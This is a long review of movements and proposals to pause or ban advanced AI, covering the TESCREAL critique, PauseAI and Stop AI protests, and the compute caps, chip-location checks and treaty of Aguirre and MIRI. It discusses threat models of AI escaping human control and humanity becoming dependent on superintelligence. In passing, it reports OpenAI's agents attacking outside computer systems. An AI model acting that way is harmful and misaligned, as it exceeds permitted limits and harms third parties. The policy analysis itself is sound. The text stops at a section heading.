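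Yoshua Bengio is difficult to fit into the theory. In May 2023, Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). At the event that summer, she said that Bengio, whom she knew, had not been part of the bundle and went into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Tegmark. She said that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had not been part of it either. Their fears show that a person can worry about AGI without first wanting a posthuman civilisation. If worrying about AGI is enough to put someone in the bundle, then everyone who warns about it is included by definition, and membership is no longer evidence of what they want.

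Many other supporters of a pause are even further from sharing this utopia. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect an AI apocalypse. Religious leaders have since joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, and presumably few of them are transhumanists.

Torres had already answered part of this objection, writing that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views but the most influential figures often do. Globaia, in a digest of the paper for general readers, adds that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about the ideas driving the race to build AGI. This is a sensible defence of the theory as an explanation of the race, but it no longer supports the claim about motives for most of the people who want a pause. When the philosopher Seth Lazar later called the account highly polemical and said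 it ignored other strands in the history of AI, Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the other strands.

If the two camps differ only about the odds of disaster, a proof that AGI is safe would turn every doomer into an accelerationist. That might well happen to Bostrom, but it is less likely with Aguirre, who doubts that a good future needs much more powerful models. His institute's later statement on superintelligence also makes public support a condition separate from safety.

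Brennan is not entirely consistent about what the disagreement is. At one point Brennan says that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within 30 years, but later says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". Brennan finds Torres's preferred society vague and, if it means an end to economic growth and to control over nature, deadly for premature babies and disabled people who rely on technology. This is a good reason to keep technology such as ventilators, but, like the child mortality figures in the dispute over *Democratising Risk*, it is a poor argument for building AGI. If the two sides do disagree about what to aim for, the critics have raised a real question. Brennan partly concedes this, and would like the discussion to include more people "who didn't obsessively read science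 fiction novels when they were 16".

### Eugenic origins and the truth of a forecast

Even a complete history of the idea that AGI could kill everyone would not settle whether the idea is true. An argument about AI has to be judged by its premises, not its origins. Scientists who detest the politics of Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", still use the statistical methods of correlation and regression that he developed.

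Besides tracing the ancestry of these ideas, Gebru and Torres say that the old attitudes persist and lead people to build systems that harm marginalised groups. Torres found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian mailing list, and says that Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but did not retract what he had written about race and intelligence. Such evidence is relevant to the character of a movement and to who should have power over AI, but it is harder to connect to particular harms. The Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's disturbing output suffered badly, as Gebru told the audience, but companies with no interest in posthumans have also exploited cheap labour.

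To examine the forecasts themselves, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe Gebru and Torres's paper as a normative map of the origins of the debate, and complain that sorting people by ideology leaves the plausibility of their predictions largely unexamined. Their review is now dated because they searched for papers in September 2024, well before OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

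The origins of a forecast matter more when people have to take it on trust, and few members of the public can check an estimate of AGI risk themselves. Ten experts who learned an idea from one another and took money from the same donors provide less evidence for it than ten who reached it separately. The overlap that Gebru and Torres describe is therefore a good reason not to count every endorsement from inside the bundle as independent confirmation. For the same reason, Bengio's and Hinton's warnings deserve more weight, even if a conversation with Tegmark helped persuade Bengio.

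### Three visions compared

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares what the rival camps say they want. It uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Such a vision includes ideas about how people should live together and a belief that science and technology can make that possible. It influences what institutions fund and what laws seem possible.

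Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, each representing a different group, on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people who fear extinction. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represented accelerationists, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) represented critical scholars of AI.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
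|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival first, and a better future only if people survive | Growth and abundance, perhaps among the stars | Technology that answers to marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety; everyone loses if superintelligence is misaligned | Markets, ambition and rewards for people who build | Solidarity, shared decisions and redistribution of power |
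| Science and technology | Capable of great progress and of total destruction | The solution to every material problem | A political choice, in which not building is an option |
| Inevitability and human control | Disaster is nearly certain unless governments agree on a global "off switch" | Free markets bring progress, and regulators obstruct it | AI deepens inequality unless communities resist |

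MIRI and Andreessen do not share a vision in these texts. Andreessen is eager for a particular future, while MIRI writes mainly about avoiding death and leaves anything better for later. Of the three texts, only DAIR's centres on refusal.

One text per group is limited evidence for comparing whole movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. An organisation that wants governments to act has good reason to write about survival and leave out the stars, which Yudkowsky has mentioned elsewhere. The three texts also had different purposes. DAIR was explaining how it does research, while Andreessen was writing a manifesto. Jasanoff's definition concerns *desirable* futures that a group shares, so a document about extinction fits it awkwardly, and readers cannot tell from a single document how many people share its view.

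Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the three narratives they compare all make the future look nearly fixed unless people adopt the remedy each narrative's proponents prefer. This, they say, narrows the choices that governments consider. Ethan Zuckerman made a related complaint in Prospect in January 2024, describing doomers and accelerationists as two camps within one set of ideas. According to DAIR, he thinks their quarrel overshadows more important conversations, such as whom AI systems include and exclude.

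Shared origins lend this some support. When both sides of a public argument share assumptions, as in Brennan's comparison with American politics, listeners may not notice that those assumptions can be disputed. But nobody in this exchange measured this effect, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. They cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments had their own reasons for that belief, including economic growth and national power, and they held it before anyone campaigned for a pause.

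## Protest groups and the choice between a pause and a permanent stop (2023–2025)

The people who protested against AI companies in 2023 did not think advanced AI was inevitable. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, building AGI takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware, and governments can interfere with both. Anyone who believes this still has to decide whether to stop AI for a while or for good. PauseAI asked for a pause, and two activists who met through the group later demanded a permanent ban.

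### When to press play

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. In *Safety First*, a WIRED profile, Meaker (2023) quotes him as saying that he cried every other day because each goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last. Seven people came to the group's first protest, in Brussels, where OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was due to speak.

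Meindertsma recalled that day in *Should we pause AI development* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he also tried to explain how a pause would end. He wanted it to last until developers can build "provably safe" AI, meaning that someone could guarantee mathematically, before releasing or even training a system, that it would not escape human control or help people make biological weapons. The host, Spencer Greenberg, could not see how a useful system would meet this standard. A program that finds security holes in software, for example, helps thieves exploit them as well as owners close them. Meindertsma called this a very good point. He said he had no idea how to build provably safe AI or exactly how to define it, and he wasn't convinced that anyone could build it.

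Meindertsma suggested that mathematicians and safety experts could write a workable standard. Before "pressing play", he said, people would also have to agree on who would own and control the AI and how it would be used. Greenberg said that a company founder might find this frustratingly vague. Meindertsma conceded that it was a bit vague, but replied that society can reverse a pause but not the creation of superhuman AI.

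That is a good reason to begin a pause, but a less convincing reason to expect the pause to end, because a government that had told voters to wait for proof of safety would find it hard to restart AI development on weaker evidence.

A long pause might also need much wider restrictions. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI warned that people may one day be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggested that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and holding back improvements in computer hardware, including quantum computers. A few years without larger models would not disrupt most people's lives, but a pause long enough to need these measures would slow computing in general.

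PauseAI writes that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and that many love gadgets or work on AI. They had been excited about what AI could do for humanity and found it hard to accept that it might be an existential risk. The group's proposal would keep almost all existing AI and most future models legal.

### A ban with no way back

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), this led them to start Stop AI in San Francisco. Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. On Morgan's account, they split from PauseAI over tactics, not over how long AI development should stop, but the new group's demand was also much stricter.

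Meindertsma shares much of Stop AI's doubt that AGI can be proven safe, so PauseAI and Stop AI differ mainly in how they would respond to it. PauseAI would let developers resume if they found a way to guarantee safety. Stop AI wants a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and would appoint to it only people who believe controlling an AGI is impossible. Officials chosen for that belief could hardly give a fair hearing to someone who claimed to have solved the problem.

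Nobody can prove that a vaccine or a bridge will stay safe forever either. Stop AI could answer that a bridge cannot kill everyone, which is a good reason to set a higher standard for AGI. But someone would then need to define that standard, and neither group has said how high it should be.

Stop AI wants a society with much less AI, and not only for the sake of survival. The group believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and it worries that people who enjoy their work will lose their purpose when machines take it. If most members of a profession voted against using an AI tool for some task in order to preserve their jobs, the government would ban that use, even if the tool were safe. Stop AI also wants to ban AI from mass surveillance and censorship, and from fields such as insurance wherever biased training data makes it do more harm than good.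 It would phase out larger neural networks to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, but would prefer that collapse to extinction.

Stop AI argues that the public is already on its side, citing a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one of its activists concedes that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably do not feel strongly yet. A person can also oppose superintelligence without wanting to outlaw AI-generated text.

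In February 2025, Stop AI's members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). The jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, who was sentenced to two weeks and expected to serve seven days (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). When she went to jail in August 2026, her supporters called it the first imprisonment over a protest against AI (NDTV, *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*). Kaufmyn had told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from "corporations running the world". She wanted ordinary people to be able to stop companies from building a harmful technology, which is close to what DAIR asked for in 2023.

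By then Stop AI had softened its tone. Matthew Hall, who became its leader in autumn 2025, thought people shut down when they are too frightened, and the group began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Kirchner was apparently unhappy with the change. That November he hit Hall after the group refused him access to its funds, and Stop AI expelled him. Stop AI kept its central demand, but in January 2026 it described this on social media as a permanent global ban on superintelligence, whereas its proposal had used the term AGI.

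Reichstadter had already left. In September 2025 he went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reproduces a post in which he recommended an article by Torres on "the rot at the heart of Anthropic". Reichstadter shares the AI safety movement's deep fear of extinction, but he treated Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, as an ally.

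Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices at the same time but asked for far less. He wanted the company's chief executive to say that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. By July 2026 Trazzi was leading Stop the AI Race, which despite its name wants a temporary halt. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* reports that during the halt people would keep using existing AI, while researchers would move from building larger models to working on narrower applications and alignment.

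### Fears that a pause would never end

In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that a pause could become indefinite. He pointed to the moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and changes to the genes that children inherit, which may never end, unlike the biologists' halt on recombinant DNA. He was unsure whether a brief AI pause would do more good than harm, but he thought an indefinite one would be substantially worse and that campaigning for a pause in general terms made that outcome more likely.

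Nuclear testing is an awkward example for Barnett, because the 1958 moratorium broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests, and a lasting ban came only with a 1963 treaty. Cloning is a better one. Many countries have banned it for decades, and few people are working out the conditions for lifting the bans. Stop AI would find that precedent encouraging.

Holly Elmore gave up a job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause, and later ran PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI. For years she had expected misaligned AGI to kill everyone because alignment research was too slow, and a pause was the first remedy she thought the public and governments might act on. She was baffled when people who had shared her fear objected that each day of delay puts more galaxies out of reach, or that nobody might ever build AGI after a successful pause. She thought humanity was very likely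 to build it eventually, unless some other catastrophe set civilisation back.

Elmore found it totally acceptable to delay life-extending technology to avoid catastrophe, but harder to contemplate losing that technology altogether. One reader replied that even a delay is a lot to ask of the many people who would die before the benefits arrived. Elmore doubted that most people think about AI this way, or would risk everyone's death for a chance of living longer.

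The claim about motives therefore fits some opponents of a pause better than it fits Elmore. She shared some of their hopes, but they were the ones who based their position on the prospect of galaxies and longer lives. Like Grace, she offers the assurance that AGI will come eventually, but this does not address the concerns of someone who wants to avoid it.

### Preferring human beings

Early in 2025 Barnett made a different objection in *The standard case for delaying AI*. If AI systems displaced humanity and built a civilisation, a utilitarian would have to count their well-being or satisfied preferences too. The loss of humanity might then be too small to outweigh what people alive now would give up by waiting. Barnett did not deny that a utilitarian argument for a pause was possible, but he thought most people who want a pause give the human species a special weight that utilitarianism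 does not.

In the discussion that followed, Barnett suggested that when someone writes that the universe would be worse without "human values", readers could substitute "North American values" and see whether the argument still sounds impartial. He said that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he was not sure that AIs would be much worse successors than future humans. He cared about his family and other people alive today, but putting the species above its members seemed to him like nationalism that puts a nation's survival above the welfare of its citizens.

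His critics answered that people may value whatever they choose, and that drawing the line at minds with preferences is as much a choice as drawing it at human beings. They also rejected the comparison with future generations, arguing that children share their parents' genes and culture, so much of what the parents cared about outlives them. They added that people alive today have inherited obligations to their successors and have no right to trade away those successors' influence to machines.

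Barnett agreed that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint, and said he was not claiming his own morality was superior. He thereby conceded most of what a pause advocate needs, because people can want humanity to continue, just as they want their own language or town to continue, without believing that an impartial judge would have to agree.

Gebru and Torres accuse people who fear AGI of wanting a vast technological civilisation, whereas Barnett accuses them of being willing to give one up because its inhabitants would not be human. Both accusations could be true of someone who wants humans and their descendants to settle space, as Yudkowsky may. Only Barnett's is true of someone who just wants people to survive, and in that case the willingness is hardly a fault.

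Barnett also took up Bostrom's point that people alive now may lose by waiting. In his example, AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause halves it. If medicine developed with AI could have saved everyone who died during the pause, 8.3% of the world's population would die preventable deaths in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. A commenter accepted this reasoning for anyone who gives future people no weight and expects each year of pause to cut the risk by less than about one percentage point. The commenter personally expected a larger cut.

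The calculation depends on AI ending nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives. If AI prevented only one death in ten, 0.83% of the population would die because of the ten-year pause, and the pause would be worthwhile.

### An ordinary human future

In January 2024, a year before that exchange, a writer on the same forum who signed as H.F. openly defended the preference that Barnett thought he saw in others. H.F. asked why people could not simply accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. In the future H.F. imagined, humans would remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth for more than about 10,000 years. Nobody would build AGI, or governments would ban it, and narrow AI would barely advance. Nobody would upload minds or pursue transhumanist projects, and everyone would grow up, age and die within about a century.

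H.F. argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it, and asked why so few organisations in effective altruism were calling for strict global bans. Most effective altruists H.F. had spoken to thought a future under such bans was undesirable or at least less than ideal. H.F. observed that even Yudkowsky would not say that nobody should ever develop AGI or alter human nature with technology. That is a fair reading. Yudkowsky demands one of the strictest halts that anyone has proposed, but he does not want the future H.F. described, and his article in TIME left room for a safe AI someday.

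One reply was that the future might hold enormous value, and that this could matter even to people who don't think creating happy people is good in itself, because they should still count "necessary people", those who will exist whatever anyone decides now. This is a weak answer to H.F., because over thousands of years the presence or absence of AGI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so almost nobody born in the distant future would exist in both cases.

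A better objection is that H.F. combined several refusals that people could make separately. A person who wants no AGI may still want a drug that slows ageing, but H.F.'s world would allow only modest gains from medicine.

H.F. had asked readers to leave aside whether anyone could stop AI and to discuss the philosophy. After the discussion, H.F. added a note that a permanent halt to technological progress no longer seemed realistic and that even a long pause might not be feasible. H.F. gave no reason in the note to think that an ordinary human future would be bad.

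### Which groups the criticism fits

PauseAI fits only a mild form of the claim about motives. Its members mostly want AI to help humanity, which is far from wanting trillions of posthumans. In the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a supporter asks opponents what chance of death they would accept "for a shot at immortality/utopia". The question takes the prize for granted, but it is aimed at people who want the prize, so it is weak evidence of the supporter's own hopes. Trazzi's group, which would keep existing AI and develop narrower kinds, fits about as well. H.F. does not fit, and neither does Stop AI, because it would let workers ban AI tools that everyone agreed were safe.

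The claim about effect applies more strongly to PauseAI. In February 2026 about 300 people marched through London with the group and Pull the Plug, a new British campaign that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers that they had different concerns, including labour, democracy, art and human dignity, but added, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, several marchers doubted that most people need AI tools at all, and a musician proposed a licensing scheme that would authorise only legitimate uses. "Slow down" summarises such views poorly, since someone who thinks AI is not worth having gains little by getting it later. The organisers did give the doubters a chance to speak, ending the day with an assembly where people discussed their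 fears in small groups.

PauseAI chose its narrow message deliberately. Fournes argues that a movement needs one clear demand, partly because hostile politicians would find it harder to capture. He sees the pause as a way to organise a large public that understands catastrophic risk and could also support other good policies. When the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew attention to AI risk in September 2026, Fournes called for Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and for Britain to host a summit on such a treaty. Two months later, hundreds of people marched through London again. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that one of them wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely.

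PauseAI also fears that the public will mistake it for a movement against technology, and it plans to distance itself from general anti-AI sentiment. This may help it win over politicians who like AI. But marchers who want less AI, however slowly it is developed, will need another organisation to argue for that.

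## Proposals to ban superintelligence and keep other AI (2025)

In 2023 AI companies ignored a request to pause for six months. By 2025 the best-known campaigners had mostly stopped proposing pauses with a fixed end date. Instead, they proposed that nobody build one kind of AI, and left people free to use most others. Such a ban is easier to support for people who like the AI they already have. But it requires a line between the banned kind and the rest, and the 2025 proposals differ greatly over where to draw it.

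### Closing the gates to AGI

The first of these proposals was *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. It describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but is not autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these properties, with more care for two than for one. He would close the "gates" to systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans.

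To prevent superintelligence, he would cap computing power. Training a model could use no more than 10^27 operations, which was more than anyone had used by March 2025, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. The H100, a common AI chip made by NVIDIA, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit. At full speed, they would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Companies would have to report any model that reached a hundredth of either limit.

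Aguirre wants a speed limit because people cannot supervise something that works far faster than they do. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times their speed. His limit would still allow a system with the raw computing power of at least a thousand people, based on Bostrom's estimate that the human brain performs at most 10^17 operations a second.

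Aguirre accepts that such caps would probably not rule out AGI, and he would deter it mainly through the courts. Companies that built a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and their executives might face prosecution. A company could escape these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. Later, the most capable systems would need a license, which regulators would grant only after developers had given numerical guarantees of safety.

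He thinks governments could enforce the caps because very few companies make advanced chips, and those companies can build locks into them. For example, a chip's location could be checked by timing its reply to a coded message. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. The plan would still begin with an ordinary pause. In an appendix, Keep the Future Human proposes that the American government ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap, and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow.

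Aguirre sets no date or test for lifting the ban. He leaves the decision to people who have a deep scientific understanding of AI and have held an inclusive global discussion. They might allow a form of AGI that humans can control, or even let machines run the world if convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well.

In the meantime people would have what he calls tool AI, systems that stay under human control however useful they become. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* about this society, he argues that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so biologists and doctors could have very powerful tools well within his proposed limits. He concedes that immortality and a cure for all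 diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". This suggests that he has postponed part of the older utopia rather than given it up, though he may only be answering readers who want immortality.

He also argues that little is lost by waiting, because if AGI does have some enormous benefit, almost everyone can enjoy it later. For people now alive, that is true only if the wait is short. At the present death rate, roughly a fifth of them would die during a 30-year halt.

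Keeping a tool from becoming an agent may be harder than Aguirre's three properties suggest. He notes that pushing one of them very far tends to increase the other two. A passive system that knows how to do nearly anything becomes autonomous as soon as someone connects it to a program that acts on its answers. He hopes engineers will learn to prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off, but when he wrote, such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties. He thinks people may be able to manage tool AI, but he isn't sure.

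### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit much lower. In their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. They also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

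Nobody can test for superintelligence, so the practical limits are again on computation. Governments would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance, and an international agency could refuse them or stop them once they were underway. The agency would presume that anyone who broke these rules was trying to build superintelligence.

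Owners would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At top speed, each chip performs 990 trillion operations a second, and all 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would take two years to reach 10^24 operations at that speed, or four years at half speed, which is more realistic.

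Limits on computation would weaken as algorithms improve. In November 2025, MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a fuller version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would have to report, could then match what 10^24 achieves today. The paper therefore proposes restricting research too, though it calls such restrictions normally a bad idea. They would cover more efficient ways to train general systems, faster AI chips and methods for spreading training across scattered computers. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for inspectors to interview.

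The table places the limits beside some real models.

| Operations used in training | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI would start monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI would ban further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | MIRI would ban all training |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 |
| 10^25 | Aguirre would require reports; GPT-4 was the first model above this level |
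| 10^27 | Aguirre would ban all training |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times as high as MIRI's. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, that gap equals a little over six years of progress.

MIRI sets its limit so low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and guessing too high could be fatal. Its researchers want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Existing models would stay in use on monitored chips, so for years the AI in daily life would be stronger than anything a company could lawfully train from scratch. The longer governments took to sign the agreement, the more models it would exempt, because it would preserve whatever models existed at signing.

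MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement led by the United States and China. Each would have a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve medium-sized training runs. Members could respond to a secret superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME. MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign all this at once. They might begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

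The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders could also insist on first dealing with unemployment and the concentration of power, which MIRI's researchers expect to remain serious problems even if someone solves alignment quickly. They admit the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and give governments powers they could abuse. They think a race would be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

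Narrow AI for medicine, science and self-driving cars could continue, in some cases above the general limit. MIRI's researchers want governments to encourage such uses, and the draft treaty invites voluntary contributions towards beneficial uses of safe AI. But a country could join the treaty without adopting any AI.

### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday." They hope that humans will explore new worlds, transform themselves and live alongside strange new minds, and they would consider it dystopian to lock civilisation into 21st-century values forever. The claim about motives is therefore true of them, though they add that none of this seems important to the book's core argument.

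Yudkowsky and Soares would first like to make people smarter, so that they can solve the alignment problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from an appealing but wrong one. They argue that handing the problem to AI would not help, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous. People a step or two smarter than Einstein would share the basic motives of other humans, and might notice their own errors before seeing them fail in practice. They would still need years or decades, so the plan works only if AI companies have already shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but are unsure that it would succeed.

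*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a second reason for enhancement that weakens the case for ever building superintelligence. It suggests that if many brilliant people sped up science and medicine, there would be much less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI. By the earlier calculation, the better life is without superintelligence, the less risk is worth taking to end a pause.

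Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, objects that enhancing human intelligence amounts to creating a successor species. The typical plan, as Beren describes it, would select embryos over many rounds for genes linked to intelligence, and could in theory produce IQs of 300 or more. The objection has less force against enhancement that goes only a step or two past Einstein. But Yudkowsky and Soares take seriously the fear that enhanced researchers might seize power, and they want enhancement to proceed slowly, with altruistic people in well-designed institutions. Embryo selection would be slow in any case, because the children would have to grow up before they could do research.

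Torres criticized the book for leaving all this out. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, they argue that its title should refer to building superintelligence *in the near future*, since a 2024 MIRI report said that never building it "would be tragic". They also quote Yudkowsky as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that care about each other. Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice, but the remark is a good reason not to let him choose humanity's future.

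Torres goes too far in saying that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible and do not care whether our species dies out. They propose a halt that could last decades, and on their book's website they call the loss of humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right. They also say plainly there that they want superintelligence eventually, though someone who reads only the book could easily miss this.

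Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres also wants a halt, but a permanent one, because Torres thinks nobody could ever control such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares offer to work with people who reject human enhancement and to argue about enhancement once the danger has passed. Torres could accept the halt on those terms without accepting anything that is supposed to follow it.

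### A sentence that almost anyone could sign

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its statement on superintelligence, a short text with none of the details in the other two proposals. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not the temporary pause sought in 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are fair, because the ban would end once someone proved that superintelligence was safe, which makes it a safety requirement too.

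The statement sets no threshold for superintelligence. In its introduction, the Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release requires this for only most such tasks, a threshold that a machine could reach much sooner. Sanders and Casar later set an even lower threshold in their bill in Congress. The institute also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or whether "strong public buy-in" means a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good opinion poll.

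The ban's effect would depend on how these gaps are filled. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. A ban with MIRI's limits would immediately stop all training of leading models.

The vagueness helped to attract signatures. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 on the first day, and PauseAI later reported a total of over 110,000. Signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly America's most senior military officer, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI.

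People could support a ban without holding any view about posthumans or distant galaxies. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought that creating superintelligent machines would be immoral, dangerous and completely unnecessary. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and turns everyone into "slop junkies" to sell advertisements. Moore's and Robinson's objections would stand even if engineers made superintelligence perfectly obedient, and Gordon-Levitt's is largely about products that companies could sell without it. The claim about motives is therefore wrong as a description of the people who support a ban.

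But these signatories did not reject an AI-filled future either. Moore wanted people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly, and Gordon-Levitt wanted AI tools to cure diseases and strengthen national security. Yuval Noah Harari and Stephen Fry similarly distinguished useful AI from superintelligence. The institute chose which remarks to publish, and its introduction to the statement opens with the hope that AI tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Someone who wants no more AI of any kind could still sign, since the statement itself doesn't mention tools.

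### Superintelligence that does what people want

Some pause advocates object even to aligned superintelligence. Elmore and De Simone of PauseAI US make this case in *Pausing AI is Progress*, an essay for the group's newsletter. They criticise fellow advocates who see a pause as a grim necessity and would resume building superintelligence as soon as they were confident that it would not kill anyone.

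They imagine an aligned system that makes better decisions than people. People ask for its advice on hard questions, then on new laws and long-term plans, and eventually depend on it for every important choice. Humans are alive and perhaps happy, but have become "a domesticated species, living aimlessly in the shadow of our own creation". This can happen without anyone seizing power, because it is sensible at each step to take the better advice.

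No human could check a system that outclassed everyone. Relying on one would therefore differ from relying on doctors and engineers, which people do without becoming domesticated, because a patient can find another doctor and doctors can check each other's work. An aligned system might respect a wish to keep certain decisions in human hands, but Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern would not be in control in any useful sense.

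The essay is weaker where Elmore and De Simone say it doesn't matter whether readers find their scenario plausible, because there are many others like it. Anyone weighing the loss of human decision-making against cures for diseases needs some idea of how likely that loss is.

Their conditions for resuming go far beyond safety. They suggest that people should first have trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment and ways to keep human judgement in law and politics. They also want broad consent, for example through a global referendum, and a comparison of the likely results with those of an indefinite pause. No private company or single country should control the system, in their view. They question whether superintelligence should be built at all and accept that it may never be. The criticism that pause campaigners discuss only speed therefore does not apply to them, even though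 their group is named after a pause.

### Whether tool AI is a different destination

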